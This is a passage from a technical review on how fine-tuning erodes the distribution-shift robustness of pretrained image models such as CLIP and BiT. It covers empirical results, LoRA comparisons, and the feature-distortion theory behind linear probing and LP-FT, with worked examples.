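Zero-shot models start partway along this curve because they have a working head before fine-tuning begins. The BiT model that classified ImageNet zero-shot was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP but had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness therefore does not require a text encoder or contrastive training. When BiT models with ImageNet heads classified CIFAR-10 images zero-shot, most of them also had some effective robustness, but no more than similar models had midway through fine-tuning.

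### How much of the peak comes from the definition

Effective robustness has a natural upper limit that depends on ID accuracy. A model that loses no accuracy under a distribution shift has an OOD accuracy equal to its ID accuracy x, so its effective robustness is x − β(x), the full drop that the trend predicts. The table gives this limit in percentage points, calculated from the logit fits that Andreassen and colleagues published.

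| ID accuracy | Limit on CIFAR-10.1 | Limit on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| 70% | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| 90% | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 7.2 | 4.7 |

The limit rises and then falls as accuracy increases. A model that always avoided exactly half of the predicted drop on CIFAR-10.1 would stay equally robust in relative terms, but its effective robustness would climb to about 7 points and then fall to 3.6 points at 95% accuracy.

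Andreassen and colleagues noticed this and divided each model's surplus by the limit. The resulting share falls slowly through most of fine-tuning, with no such peak in the middle. So the late loss is real, but the early rise comes at least partly from how the surplus is defined. By this measure, the models begin to lose robustness well before the surplus peaks.

Because the trend is curved, combining two ordinary models can also produce positive effective robustness, even though neither is unusually robust. Andreassen and colleagues describe a "mixed classifier", which classifies each image with one of two such models, chosen at random. Suppose one model guesses at random and scores 10% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, while the other is an ordinary network that scores 95% on CIFAR-10 and 87.8% on CIFAR-10.1. Using each model half the time gives 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and 48.9% on CIFAR-10.1.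 The trend predicts 40.4% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with 52.5% on CIFAR-10, so the mixture has an effective robustness of 8.5 points.

A high surplus at middling accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own. The comparison with randomly initialised networks is much better evidence, because those networks show no surplus at the same accuracies.

### What makes the peak higher

Larger models generally had higher peaks, and so did models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. Among the two larger BiT sizes fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, those pretrained on JFT peaked highest and those pretrained on ImageNet lowest. At the smallest size, however, the ImageNet model peaked higher than both the JFT model of the same size and the larger ImageNet models. Andreassen and colleagues could not explain this, and they did not have access to the details of the pretraining.

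To separate the effect of dataset size from that of variety, they fine-tuned R101x3 models pretrained on random fractions of JFT, from 1.28 million to 128 million images. Peak effective robustness rose with the number of images up to 32 million and then levelled off. All the models had the same number of pretraining steps, which may be why the extra images stopped helping.

Fine-tuning on a narrower dataset can reduce the robustness a model shows on a later task. Two versions of BiT were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and one was then trained on the smaller 1,000-class ImageNet. When both were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, effective robustness peaked about 1 point lower in the version with the extra stage.

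The choice of fine-tuning images also affected effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by a published difficulty score and trained a ResNet-18 on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random images, with 500 per class in each set. Training on the hardest images gave the highest effective robustness, even when the network was randomly initialised, but lower CIFAR-10 accuracy than training on the random images.

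One possible reason is that CIFAR-10.1 contains harder images than CIFAR-10, so hard training images resemble its images more closely. In that case, the gain would be specific to this test set. Hard training images might also help because they are more varied, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

All of these comparisons are of peak effective robustness during fine-tuning, which may differ from the effective robustness that remains at the end. In some later experiments, models pretrained on a larger dataset were less robust after fine-tuning than models pretrained on a smaller one.

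### Which images the robust models get right

Two models with the same accuracy can be right about different images. To see whether this was the case here, Andreassen and colleagues used a measure called dominance probability, which Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra introduced in 2020. For a model fᵢ and a model fⱼ that is at least as accurate, it is

P(fᵢ(x) = y and fⱼ(x) ≠ y),

the share of all images that the weaker model classifies correctly and the stronger one does not.

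For two models with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the dominance probability is zero if the stronger model is right about everything the weaker one gets right. If their errors are independent, it is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. It cannot exceed 20%, because the stronger model is wrong on only 20% of examples.

Mania and Sra proved that models lie close to a common accuracy trend if their dominance probabilities are low and the two test distributions are close in a particular sense. If a model lies far from the trend, at least one of these conditions must fail. Andreassen and colleagues found that the first condition fails, because the JFT model at its peak and a zero-shot CLIP model both had higher dominance probabilities on ImageNet than any of the ordinary models. The researchers found no violation of the second condition for ImageNetV2, which is unsurprising because that dataset was built to copy ImageNet.

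After full fine-tuning, the JFT model's predictions overlapped with those of ordinary models about as much as ordinary models' predictions overlap with each other. After linear probing, CLIP had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2, but its average dominance probability was still slightly higher than that of the fully trained JFT model, which had kept about 1 point of effective robustness, so unusual predictions alone are evidently not enough to make a model effectively robust.

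The difference also shows up on the hardest images. Every ordinary model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, about 2,400 pictures. The best JFT model got 237 of them right, roughly 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Those 237 images come from 198 classes, with at most three from any one class, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in them.

They suggest that images have the same order of difficulty for ordinary models. Almost all of these models classify the easy images correctly, and each gain in accuracy comes from classifying slightly harder ones correctly. The order seems to differ for models pretrained on more varied data, perhaps because that data includes images unlike any in the fine-tuning dataset. No experiment in the paper tests this hypothesis directly.

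### Attempts to keep the surplus

If a model becomes less robust because it loses what it learned in pretraining, continuing to train it on pretraining images should help. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while continuing to train it on ImageNet through a second head, with 1, 10 or 100 ImageNet batches for every CIFAR-10 batch.

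The replay buffer prevented most of the forgetting. Without replay, ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% before fine-tuning to 39% by the time the network reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With replay, it was still 63% at the end. Effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 disappeared anyway, at all three mixing ratios. A network therefore doesn't have to forget its pretraining task to lose effective robustness, at least if it is small and pretrained on ImageNet.

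Another possible cause of the erosion was the randomly initialized head. Mapping each CIFAR-10 class to the matching ImageNet classes allowed fine-tuning to start from the pretrained ImageNet head instead, but effective robustness did not last any longer. Adding ImageNet images to the fine-tuning data, with the same head, made no difference, and neither did a mild penalty for moving the head's weights away from their pretrained values. A strong penalty kept the model from reaching high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

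Since hard images had produced a higher peak, they also tried ending training on them. They began with the full CIFAR-10 training set and gradually removed the easiest images until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 were left in the last epoch. This had no visible effect on effective robustness. When they further trained a model that already had high accuracy, using only hard images, its effective robustness rose but its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell.

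According to the journal version, WiSE-FT later preserved effective robustness at high accuracy by interpolating weights. The method needs a zero-shot model to start from, but most models in these experiments were ordinary image classifiers.

### Falling behind the trend and falling outright

The models that Andreassen and colleagues tracked lost effective robustness while their OOD accuracy was still rising, so someone who only wanted the highest OOD accuracy would have kept training. In other cases, fine-tuning lowers OOD accuracy itself.

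Wortsman and colleagues give zero-shot and fine-tuned accuracies for six models, which show both kinds of loss. ALIGN and BASIC are image-text models similar to CLIP, while ViT-H/14 learned from the fixed labels of JFT. The middle columns of the table give percent accuracy before and after end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the second of these columns is an average over the five shifted test sets. The last column is calculated from these accuracies using the logit baseline from the worked example.

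| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 → 81.3 | 58.1 → 53.8 | 6.5 → 0.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 → 86.2 | 73.4 → 68.6 | 5.8 → −0.1 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 → 88.2 | 74.6 → 75.0 | 5.7 → 0.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 → 85.4 | 65.3 → 69.8 | 5.7 → 1.8 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 → 86.2 | 74.5 → 73.2 | 3.6 → 0.9 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 → 87.5 | 84.1 → 76.3 | 4.5 → 1.1 |

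All six models lost most of their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but the changes in their mean OOD accuracy ranged from −7.8 to +4.5 points. The JFT and BiT models became more accurate on the shifted images, while both CLIP models and BASIC-L became clearly less accurate. BASIC-L lost 0.7 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, where the other five models each gained at least 3.7.

ALIGN's mean barely moved because losses of 6.2 points on ObjectNet and 3.6 on ImageNet-R offset its 10.0-point gain on ImageNetV2.

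These results don't make clear why some models lose accuracy on the shifted sets. The size of the gain on ImageNet doesn't predict it, since CLIP ViT-B/16 gained 13.0 points on ImageNet and lost 4.3 on the shifted sets, while the JFT model gained 12.5 on ImageNet and 4.5 on the shifted sets. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, and the BASIC models were fine-tuned with a contrastive loss on only half of ImageNet.

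Linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged but can still lower OOD accuracy. In the worked example, it lowered CLIP's mean accuracy over the five shifted sets by 0.8 points. The original CLIP paper reported a slightly larger drop over the same five sets, from 73.3% to 71.8%, while ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but fell by 1.9 to 4.7 points on each of the other four sets.

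Accuracy fell much more on two test sets made of video frames. With only the linear head trained, CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 86.5% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 95.8% to 66.5% on YTBB-Robust.

Fine-tuning helps a great deal when the zero-shot model is poor at the task and so has little ability to lose. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite photographs labelled by land use, zero-shot CLIP had an accuracy of 23.8% in the worst region of the OOD test set, and end-to-end fine-tuning raised this to 46.0%. On iWildCam, fine-tuning raised CLIP's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, averaged over species) from 15.5% to 39.9% on unfamiliar camera traps.

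OOD accuracy also rises on CIFAR-10.1, a close remake of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning CLIP on CIFAR-10 raised its CIFAR-10.1 accuracy from 92.5% to 95.9%. The fine-tuned model scored 98.6% on CIFAR-10, and the trend predicts 95.5% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with that score. Its effective robustness was therefore only 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero with about 2,000 test images.

### The effect of the learning rate

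Training settings that barely affect CLIP's ID accuracy can strongly affect how much OOD accuracy it loses. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a range of learning rates, which control the size of each update to the weights. After ten epochs, the accuracy of models trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

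Raising the learning rate over a wider range, from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered OOD accuracy by 8. The number of epochs had a similar effect, and the pattern held when the training images were randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured.

This matters in practice because people usually choose the learning rate and stopping point by ID accuracy. A difference of 0.3 points is small enough to look like noise, and anyone who picked the better ImageNet score could end up with a model that is much less accurate on sketches or unusual photographs. Saving checkpoints does not solve the problem by itself, because choosing the right one requires OOD images. Wortsman and colleagues also found that stopping early gave worse combinations of ID and OOD accuracy than interpolating between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights.

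Andreassen and colleagues found almost no effect of the learning rate, but they tested it with a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10.1, a close remake of the fine-tuning dataset, and compared the models at equal ID accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues compared CLIP models at the end of fine-tuning, on shifts that included drawings and deliberately difficult photographs. The two results are compatible if a high learning rate mostly harms accuracy on images that look very different from the fine-tuning data.

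### Attention drift in CLIP

More recently, Xia (2026), an independent researcher, looked inside the encoder for changes that accompany the loss. The preprint, *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, compares end-to-end fine-tuning of the image encoder with LoRA. LoRA keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and learns small corrections to some of them, where each correction is the product of two thin matrices. Comparisons between the two methods often use a different learning rate for each, which makes it unclear whether the method or the learning rate caused the result.

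Xia fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds. Both methods used the same four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with five random seeds each, making 80 runs in total. Each fine-tuned encoder then classified CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, zero-shot with CLIP's text encoder. The pretrained model scores 60.2% on this test.

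| Fine-tuned on | Method | Mean accuracy on the fine-tuning task | Mean zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | End-to-end | 98.96% | 11.28% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets | End-to-end | 88.94% | 8.54% |
| Pets | LoRA | 70.76% | 58.01% |

LoRA kept far more of CLIP's zero-shot ability than end-to-end fine-tuning did. Part of its advantage on Pets comes from runs that hardly learned the task, since LoRA reached only 19.1% there at the lowest learning rate. At the highest rate, however, it reached 91.9% on Pets and 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while the best setting for end-to-end fine-tuning reached 91.2% and 5.0%.

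The same learning rate can change the model by different amounts, because LoRA and end-to-end fine-tuning update different sets of weights. LoRA can learn little at a rate that suits end-to-end fine-tuning, as in the run with 19.1% accuracy. Matching the learning rates removes one difference between the methods, but it is more informative to compare runs with equal task accuracy, like the two above.

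Attention drift is a change in which parts of an image the encoder takes information from. A vision transformer divides the image into patches (49 for ViT-B/32), and in each layer a summary token collects information from them with varying weights. Xia measured the entropy of these weights, which is higher when attention is spread over more patches.

End-to-end fine-tuning on EuroSAT raised the average entropy by 1.8% at the lowest learning rate and lowered it by 4.0% at the highest. With LoRA, entropy rose slightly at every rate. Entropy fell most in the late layers. On Pets at the highest rate, entropy in the last layer fell by 20.3% with end-to-end fine-tuning and by 11.5% with LoRA.

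Runs in which attention stayed broad tended to keep more zero-shot accuracy, with a correlation of 0.61 for EuroSAT and 0.90 for Pets. Xia treats attention drift as a description of how much the model has changed and does not claim that it causes the loss of accuracy. The learning rate and the choice of method affect both attention and accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if narrower attention did no harm. Penalties designed to keep attention broad raised its entropy, but none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of penalties tested.

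The study doesn't measure the loss of effective robustness, as the ImageNet experiments do. CIFAR-100 has different classes from the fine-tuning datasets, so there is no ID accuracy on the same labels and no baseline trend from which to calculate effective robustness. A low CIFAR-100 score also doesn't necessarily mean that the image encoder can no longer tell the classes apart. The text encoder doesn't change, so if fine-tuning moves the image vectors, they may no longer match the text vectors for their classes. Training a new linear head on CIFAR-100 would show how much visual information the image encoder retains.

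### What tracking can show about the cause

Measuring effective robustness at each checkpoint shows when it falls but not why, because several other things change at the same time. ID accuracy rises, the head moves away from its starting point, the encoder's weights change, and the model's predictions become more like those of ordinary classifiers. All of these will correlate with the drop in effective robustness. Separating their effects requires experiments that hold one of them fixed, as a few of the results above do.

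Effective robustness disappeared even though the replay buffer kept accuracy on the pretraining task nearly constant. It also disappeared on the remade test sets in the BiT experiments, where the encoder was fixed and only the weight the head gave to each feature changed. Training the head on ImageNet alone does not favor features that also work on other images if different features separate the ImageNet training classes slightly better.

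For CLIP, the results in the worked example suggest that the head and the encoder both contribute to the loss, in proportions that vary by test set. On ImageNet-Sketch, training the head alone produces 2.2 of the 3.0 points lost with end-to-end fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, it produces 1.6 of the 12.3 points. The difference between the two methods is only a rough estimate of the encoder's share, because end-to-end fine-tuning also trains the head and reached an ImageNet accuracy 1.0 point higher. The leading theory of why an encoder becomes less accurate on other images as it adapts to ImageNet is feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features along directions present in the training data and leaves the others as they were.

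## Theory: how fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) worked out the feature distortion argument exactly for a network with two linear layers. They proved that fine-tuning this network from a randomly initialised head leaves some error on OOD inputs even if the pretrained features are perfect, whereas linear probing leaves none. Because the proof covers only this simple network, it is a possible explanation for what happens in CLIP. Later work has partly supported and partly complicated that explanation.

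### A network with two linear layers

The network takes an input x made up of d numbers, turns it into k features, and combines the features into a single output:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The k × d matrix B is the encoder and the vector v is the head. The task is regression with squared-error loss. The encoder and head together compute the same function as a single weight vector, w = Bᵀv. The split into two layers matters because training adjusts v and B separately, and the solution it reaches depends on where both start.

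Kumar and colleagues make these assumptions:

- Some encoder B⋆ and head v⋆ give the right output for every input, so the same features work for ID and OOD data. The true weights are w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆.
- The pretrained encoder B₀ is close to B⋆. Both have perpendicular rows of length 1, and the distance between them is at most ε. The distance ignores rotations of the features, because a matching rotation of the head cancels them.
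- The training inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, span a subspace S with m dimensions, where 1 ≤ m < d − k. Many directions in the input space therefore never occur in training.
- OOD inputs occur in every direction, so their second-moment matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] is invertible.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It starts from B₀ and a head v₀ that is random or zero.

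Typical sizes might be d = 10,000, k = 100 and m = 5,000. The assumption of good features is most plausible when the pretraining data includes inputs similar to both the ID and the OOD data. For example, CLIP's web images include both photographs and sketches.

### Why only some features change

If Y holds the target outputs, the training loss is L = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

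∇L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Let u be a direction perpendicular to every training input. Then Xu = 0, so (∇L)u = 0, and fine-tuning leaves the features Bu unchanged while changing the features of the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

The head v changes at the same time as the encoder B. Under gradient flow, vvᵀ and BBᵀ change at the same rate, so the difference vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant throughout training. If the head has to change a lot, the encoder must therefore change too.

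The head adapts to the changed features because only those occur in training. An OOD input from outside the training subspace still has its old features, which the head no longer fits.

### A two-dimensional example (author's own)

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the argument with a drawing in two dimensions. The numbers below are the author's own.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct output is the sum of the two inputs. The network has one feature, which pretraining has set to B₀ = (0.707, 0.707). This points in the same direction as the true weights, so a head of √2, or about 1.414, gives the correct output for every input. The head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.

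Fine-tuning goes as follows:

1. The second part of the training input is zero, so b₂ stays at 0.707. Only v and b₁ change.
2. The conserved quantity is v² − b₁², which starts at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and stays there.
3. Training ends when the output is correct, which means vb₁ = 1. Together with step 2, this gives b₁ = 1.132 and v = 0.884.
4. The final weights are v(b₁, b₂), or about (1, 0.62).

The network now gives the correct output for (1, 0) but outputs 0.62 for (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1. Linear probing can change only v, so it must raise v to 1.414, which makes the weights (1, 1). If fine-tuning starts from this probed head, as in LP-FT, the training error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay at (1, 1).

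How much damage fine-tuning does depends on the starting head:

| Starting head | Weights after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1.414 (from linear probing) | (1, 1.00) |
| 1 | (1, 0.80) |
| 0 | (1, 0.62) |
| −1 | (1, −0.80) |

In the last row, the head starts with the wrong sign. Training reverses the sign of b₁ instead of the head's, so the network's output for (0, 1) is now negative. All four networks fit the training input perfectly, so ID error does not distinguish them.

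### The theorem

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues gives a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning. Let R₀ be the subspace spanned by the rows of B₀, and let S⊥ be the set of directions perpendicular to the training data. If cos θ(R₀, S⊥) > 0, then at every time t during fine-tuning,

√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

Here L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs, and σ_min(Σ) is the smallest singular value of Σ. The angle θ is the largest principal angle between the two subspaces. Its cosine is above zero when every direction that the encoder responds to lies at least partly outside the training subspace. The remaining quantity, φ, measures how badly the starting head is aligned with the ideal one:

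φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the fine-tuned network has very low OOD error at some point during training. The features outside the training subspace have not changed, so the head would have to be close to v⋆ to use them correctly. The head started far from v⋆, so it must have changed a lot, and the encoder must have changed with it. But the encoder changes only within the training subspace, so the features there would no longer match v⋆, and the network would be wrong on inputs in that subspace.

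In the two-dimensional example, with Σ equal to the identity matrix, the bound is 0.24 and the actual root error is 0.38. (The example has m = d − k, just outside the stated range, but the proof needs only m ≤ d − k.)

The bound is much weaker in high dimensions. For the typical sizes above, it is only about 0.015 if the training subspace is randomly oriented, the head starts at zero and the true weights have length 1. A network that always outputs zero would have a root error of 1. The bound also disappears once the feature error ε reaches about 0.015. Both figures are rough because the proof drops constant factors and the estimate of the angle ignores logarithms. The theorem shows that the OOD error cannot reach zero when the features are good enough, but it gives little idea of how large the error is.

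Worse features lower the bound because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, the encoder's original errors and those introduced by fine-tuning could cancel out. They consider this unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Comparison with linear probing

Linear probing keeps B₀, so its OOD error depends on how good the pretrained features are. Kumar and colleagues show that its root error is at most proportional to ε. As the features approach perfection, this error goes to zero while the bound for fine-tuning stays above zero, so the ratio of the two errors,

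L_ood(linear probing) / L_ood(fine-tuning at time t),

goes to zero in probability, whatever the time t.

This comparison, their Theorem 3.5, needs stronger assumptions than the bound. The ID data must lie in the m-dimensional subspace S, where k < m < d − k, and be spread continuously over it. There must also be at least m training examples. Finally, the ideal features must overlap with both the training subspace and its complement, meaning that both cosines are nonzero. A randomly chosen subspace meets this condition with probability 1.

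For normally distributed data, Kumar and colleagues also derive how good the features have to be. Linear probing has the lower OOD error with probability at least 1 − δ if ε is below a constant times

cos θ(R⋆, S⊥) · cos² θ(R⋆, S) · δ² / (√k · log(n/δ)),

where R⋆ is the subspace spanned by the rows of B⋆ and n is the number of training examples. The requirement becomes stricter as the number of features grows.

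On ID data, fine-tuning instead does better than linear probing. If the pretrained features are imperfect, a head trained on the frozen encoder generally cannot fit all the training data, so linear probing leaves some ID error. Fine-tuning can adjust the encoder until the fit is exact, which brings ID error to zero. CLIP shows the same trade-off in the worked example from the first section.

Early stopping does not help in this setting because the bound holds throughout training. The table shows fine-tuning in the two-dimensional example, with the head initialized to 0.

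| Weight on the training direction | Weight on the unseen direction | Ratio of unseen to training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Both weights should be 1. The unseen one rises throughout training but never exceeds 0.62, so stopping earlier would only make the network worse. In real networks, Kumar and colleagues found that even when they used OOD data to choose fine-tuning's stopping point and learning rate, it still trailed linear probing, with an average OOD accuracy of 61.3% against 67.1% over ten distribution shifts.

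### Starting from a probed head

The bound depends on φ, the misalignment of the starting head, which suggests training the head before the encoder, as LP-FT does. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the pretrained features are perfect and the same two cosines, with R₀ in place of R⋆, are nonzero, LP-FT has zero OOD error at all times, while fine-tuning from a random head always has positive OOD error.

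The condition is severe because, with perfect features, linear probing already solves the task and the fine-tuning that follows changes nothing, as in the two-dimensional example. Fine-tuning after probing is useful only when the features are imperfect, and Kumar and colleagues could not derive an upper bound on the OOD error for that case. They describe the result as a "first cut". The evidence that LP-FT does better than linear probing on OOD data is therefore experimental.

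The same reasoning applies to other ways of training only part of a network. The workshop abstract *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* recommends tuning only prefixes, embedding layers or the head to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

### Does the theory predict a rise and fall?

The theorem compares fine-tuning with linear probing, not with networks trained from scratch, so it does not predict the rise and fall of effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues observed.

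We can extend the two-dimensional example by adding a network trained from scratch, with both b₁ and b₂ starting near zero. Training never changes b₂, so this network's weight on the unseen direction stays near zero. The pretrained network's lead in that direction is then its own weight there, which grows from 0 to 0.62 and never shrinks. The example therefore reproduces the early rise in effective robustness but not the later fall.

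The ratio in the last column of the table is closer to the measurements. It starts at 1, when the network improves equally in both directions, and falls steadily to 0.62. Andreassen and colleagues saw a similar decline when they divided effective robustness by its maximum possible value at each ID accuracy. The resemblance is loose because the example deals with weights instead of accuracy, and its network never falls back to the level of one trained from scratch.

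The BiT models in those experiments lost most of their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 even with frozen encoders, so feature distortion cannot be the only cause of the erosion.

Kumar and colleagues call their finding stronger than that of Andreassen and colleagues because fine-tuning does no better than linear probing at any point in training. But their finding compares fine-tuning with linear probing, while effective robustness is measured against the baseline trend. A fine-tuned model could do worse than a probed one throughout training and still be well above that trend, or both could end up on it.

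### Nonlinear networks and classification

In a deep network, images do not divide neatly into those whose features change and those whose features stay the same. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to such networks with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. They also replaced the squared error with cross-entropy. If h(x) stands for the features of an input x, fine-tuning changes them by

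h(x) − h₀(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label of training example i and the predicted probabilities. Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how much a weight update that changes the features of xᵢ also changes those of x. In the linear network, Θ is zero whenever x is perpendicular to xᵢ, which recovers the result of Kumar and colleagues. In a deep network, Θ is usually nonzero, so the amount of distortion varies between images, and features change most for images that are similar to the training images as measured by Θ.

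The formula supports using LP-FT, since probing shrinks the errors δᵢ before the encoder starts to change. Tomihari and Sato also found a reason that the linear theory misses. Training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the head weights while some training examples remain misclassified, and a linear probe can rarely classify them all correctly. The head therefore grows more during linear probing than during fine-tuning. A larger head can produce the same change in class scores from a smaller change in the features, so the encoder needs to change less.

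As a side effect, the predicted probabilities become less reliable. Tomihari and Sato correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a constant.

With cross-entropy, LP-FT also keeps changing the features after probing, unlike in the two-dimensional example. A predicted probability never quite reaches 1, so δᵢ never reaches zero.

The tangent-kernel approximation is most accurate when the weights stay near their starting point. It is therefore least reliable for long fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the conditions under which Wortsman and colleagues saw CLIP lose the most OOD accuracy. Tomihari and Sato tested their analysis on language models, so the evidence that it applies to image encoders is less direct.

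### Heads that are already good

Kumar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning CLIP from its zero-shot head could work as a form of LP-FT. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP from that head, and it still lost OOD accuracy. The theorem cannot explain this loss. If the zero-shot head is close to the ideal one, φ is small and the bound may be zero or negative, so it would not rule out any outcome.

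A second two-dimensional example, also the author's own, shows how training can harm a network with a good head. The true weights are still (1, 1), and the training input is still (1, 0). The pretrained feature is now slightly off, at (0.6, 0.8), and the head starts at 1.25, so the starting weights are (0.75, 1). These are correct in the unseen direction and too low in the training direction.

| Method | Final weights | Error in the unseen direction |
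|---|---|---|
| No training | (0.75, 1.00) | 0.00 |
| Linear probing | (1, 1.33) | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning from the good head | (1, 1.06) | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning from a head of 0 | (1, 0.73) | 0.27 |

All three kinds of training increase the error in the unseen direction, and linear probing increases it the most. Linear probing can raise the first weight only by scaling up the whole feature, which makes the second weight too high. Fine-tuning can make part of the correction by changing b₁ alone. LP-FT would stay at (1, 1.33) because the probed head already fits the training input.

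This could be why linear probing reduces CLIP's accuracy on sketches and renditions without changing any features. The example does not fully match CLIP, because end-to-end fine-tuning reduced CLIP's OOD accuracy more than linear probing did. But it does show that linear probing's advantage depends on very good features. The feature here is only 0.14 away from the ideal one, yet fine-tuning still does better in the unseen direction from either starting head.

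### Which features the model learns to use

The theory describes how much the features change, but not whether the model comes to rely on useful or misleading ones. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) argue that the kind of feature it relies on matters just as much. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple cues, such as textures and backgrounds, when more complex ones would generalise better.

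To test for it, they built images that paired a CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit. The picture determined the label, but in training the digit matched the class 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, so a model could do well by using the digit alone. For the OOD test, they paired pictures from another dataset, STL-10, with random digits. The table shows accuracy on that test.

| Digit matches the class in training | Linear probing | End-to-end fine-tuning | LP-FT |
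|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 84.2% |
| 99% | 78.6% | 36.3% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 77.0% | 27.0% | 75.5% |

Models fine-tuned end to end relied heavily on the digit, even though the pretrained encoder had features that could recognise the pictures. LP-FT did best when the digit was sometimes wrong in training. When the digit was always or almost always right, LP-FT did slightly worse than linear probing, so the extra fine-tuning had increased the model's reliance on the digit.

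In the gradient formula, the update to each feature is proportional to the head's weight on it. If the probed head mostly uses a simple feature, fine-tuning hardly improves the complex ones, which may explain why a probed head does not always protect against shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues raise a similar concern and try to prevent the problem by making the probing stage harder, for example by perturbing the features to change the head's predictions as much as possible.

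Their results on CIFAR-10 also show that distortion alone does not determine OOD accuracy. They measured how similar the encoder's features were before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change. Ordinary LP-FT had a similarity of 0.785 and an average accuracy of 86.8% on STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1. The harder probing stage left similarity almost the same, at 0.784, but raised accuracy to 89.0%. End-to-end fine-tuning changed the features much more, with a similarity of 0.683, and still reached 87.5%. Some tasks evidently require large changes to the features, so limiting distortion is not the best policy for them.

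### Work from 2025 and 2026

*FACT* (2026) applies the feature distortion argument to active fine-tuning, where an algorithm picks a few images for people to label, and concludes that training all the weights is a poor choice with so little data. This fits the linear model, in which fewer training examples leave more directions unseen.

Other recent work treats distortion as one cause among several. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives a theorem in which robust fine-tuning depends on how far the weights move from their pretrained values, how sharply the loss rises around the final weights, and how stable the features are between ID and OOD data. According to its analysis, a method that keeps the features stable can still lose OOD accuracy if the weights move too far.

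*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tested methods that keep a model's weights, features or outputs close to their pretrained values, and found that these methods do not improve OOD robustness for every architecture. It recommends constraining the model's predictions on simulated OOD images instead. Like Kumar and colleagues, it holds that fine-tuning should preserve something from pretraining, but it does not agree that this should always be the features.

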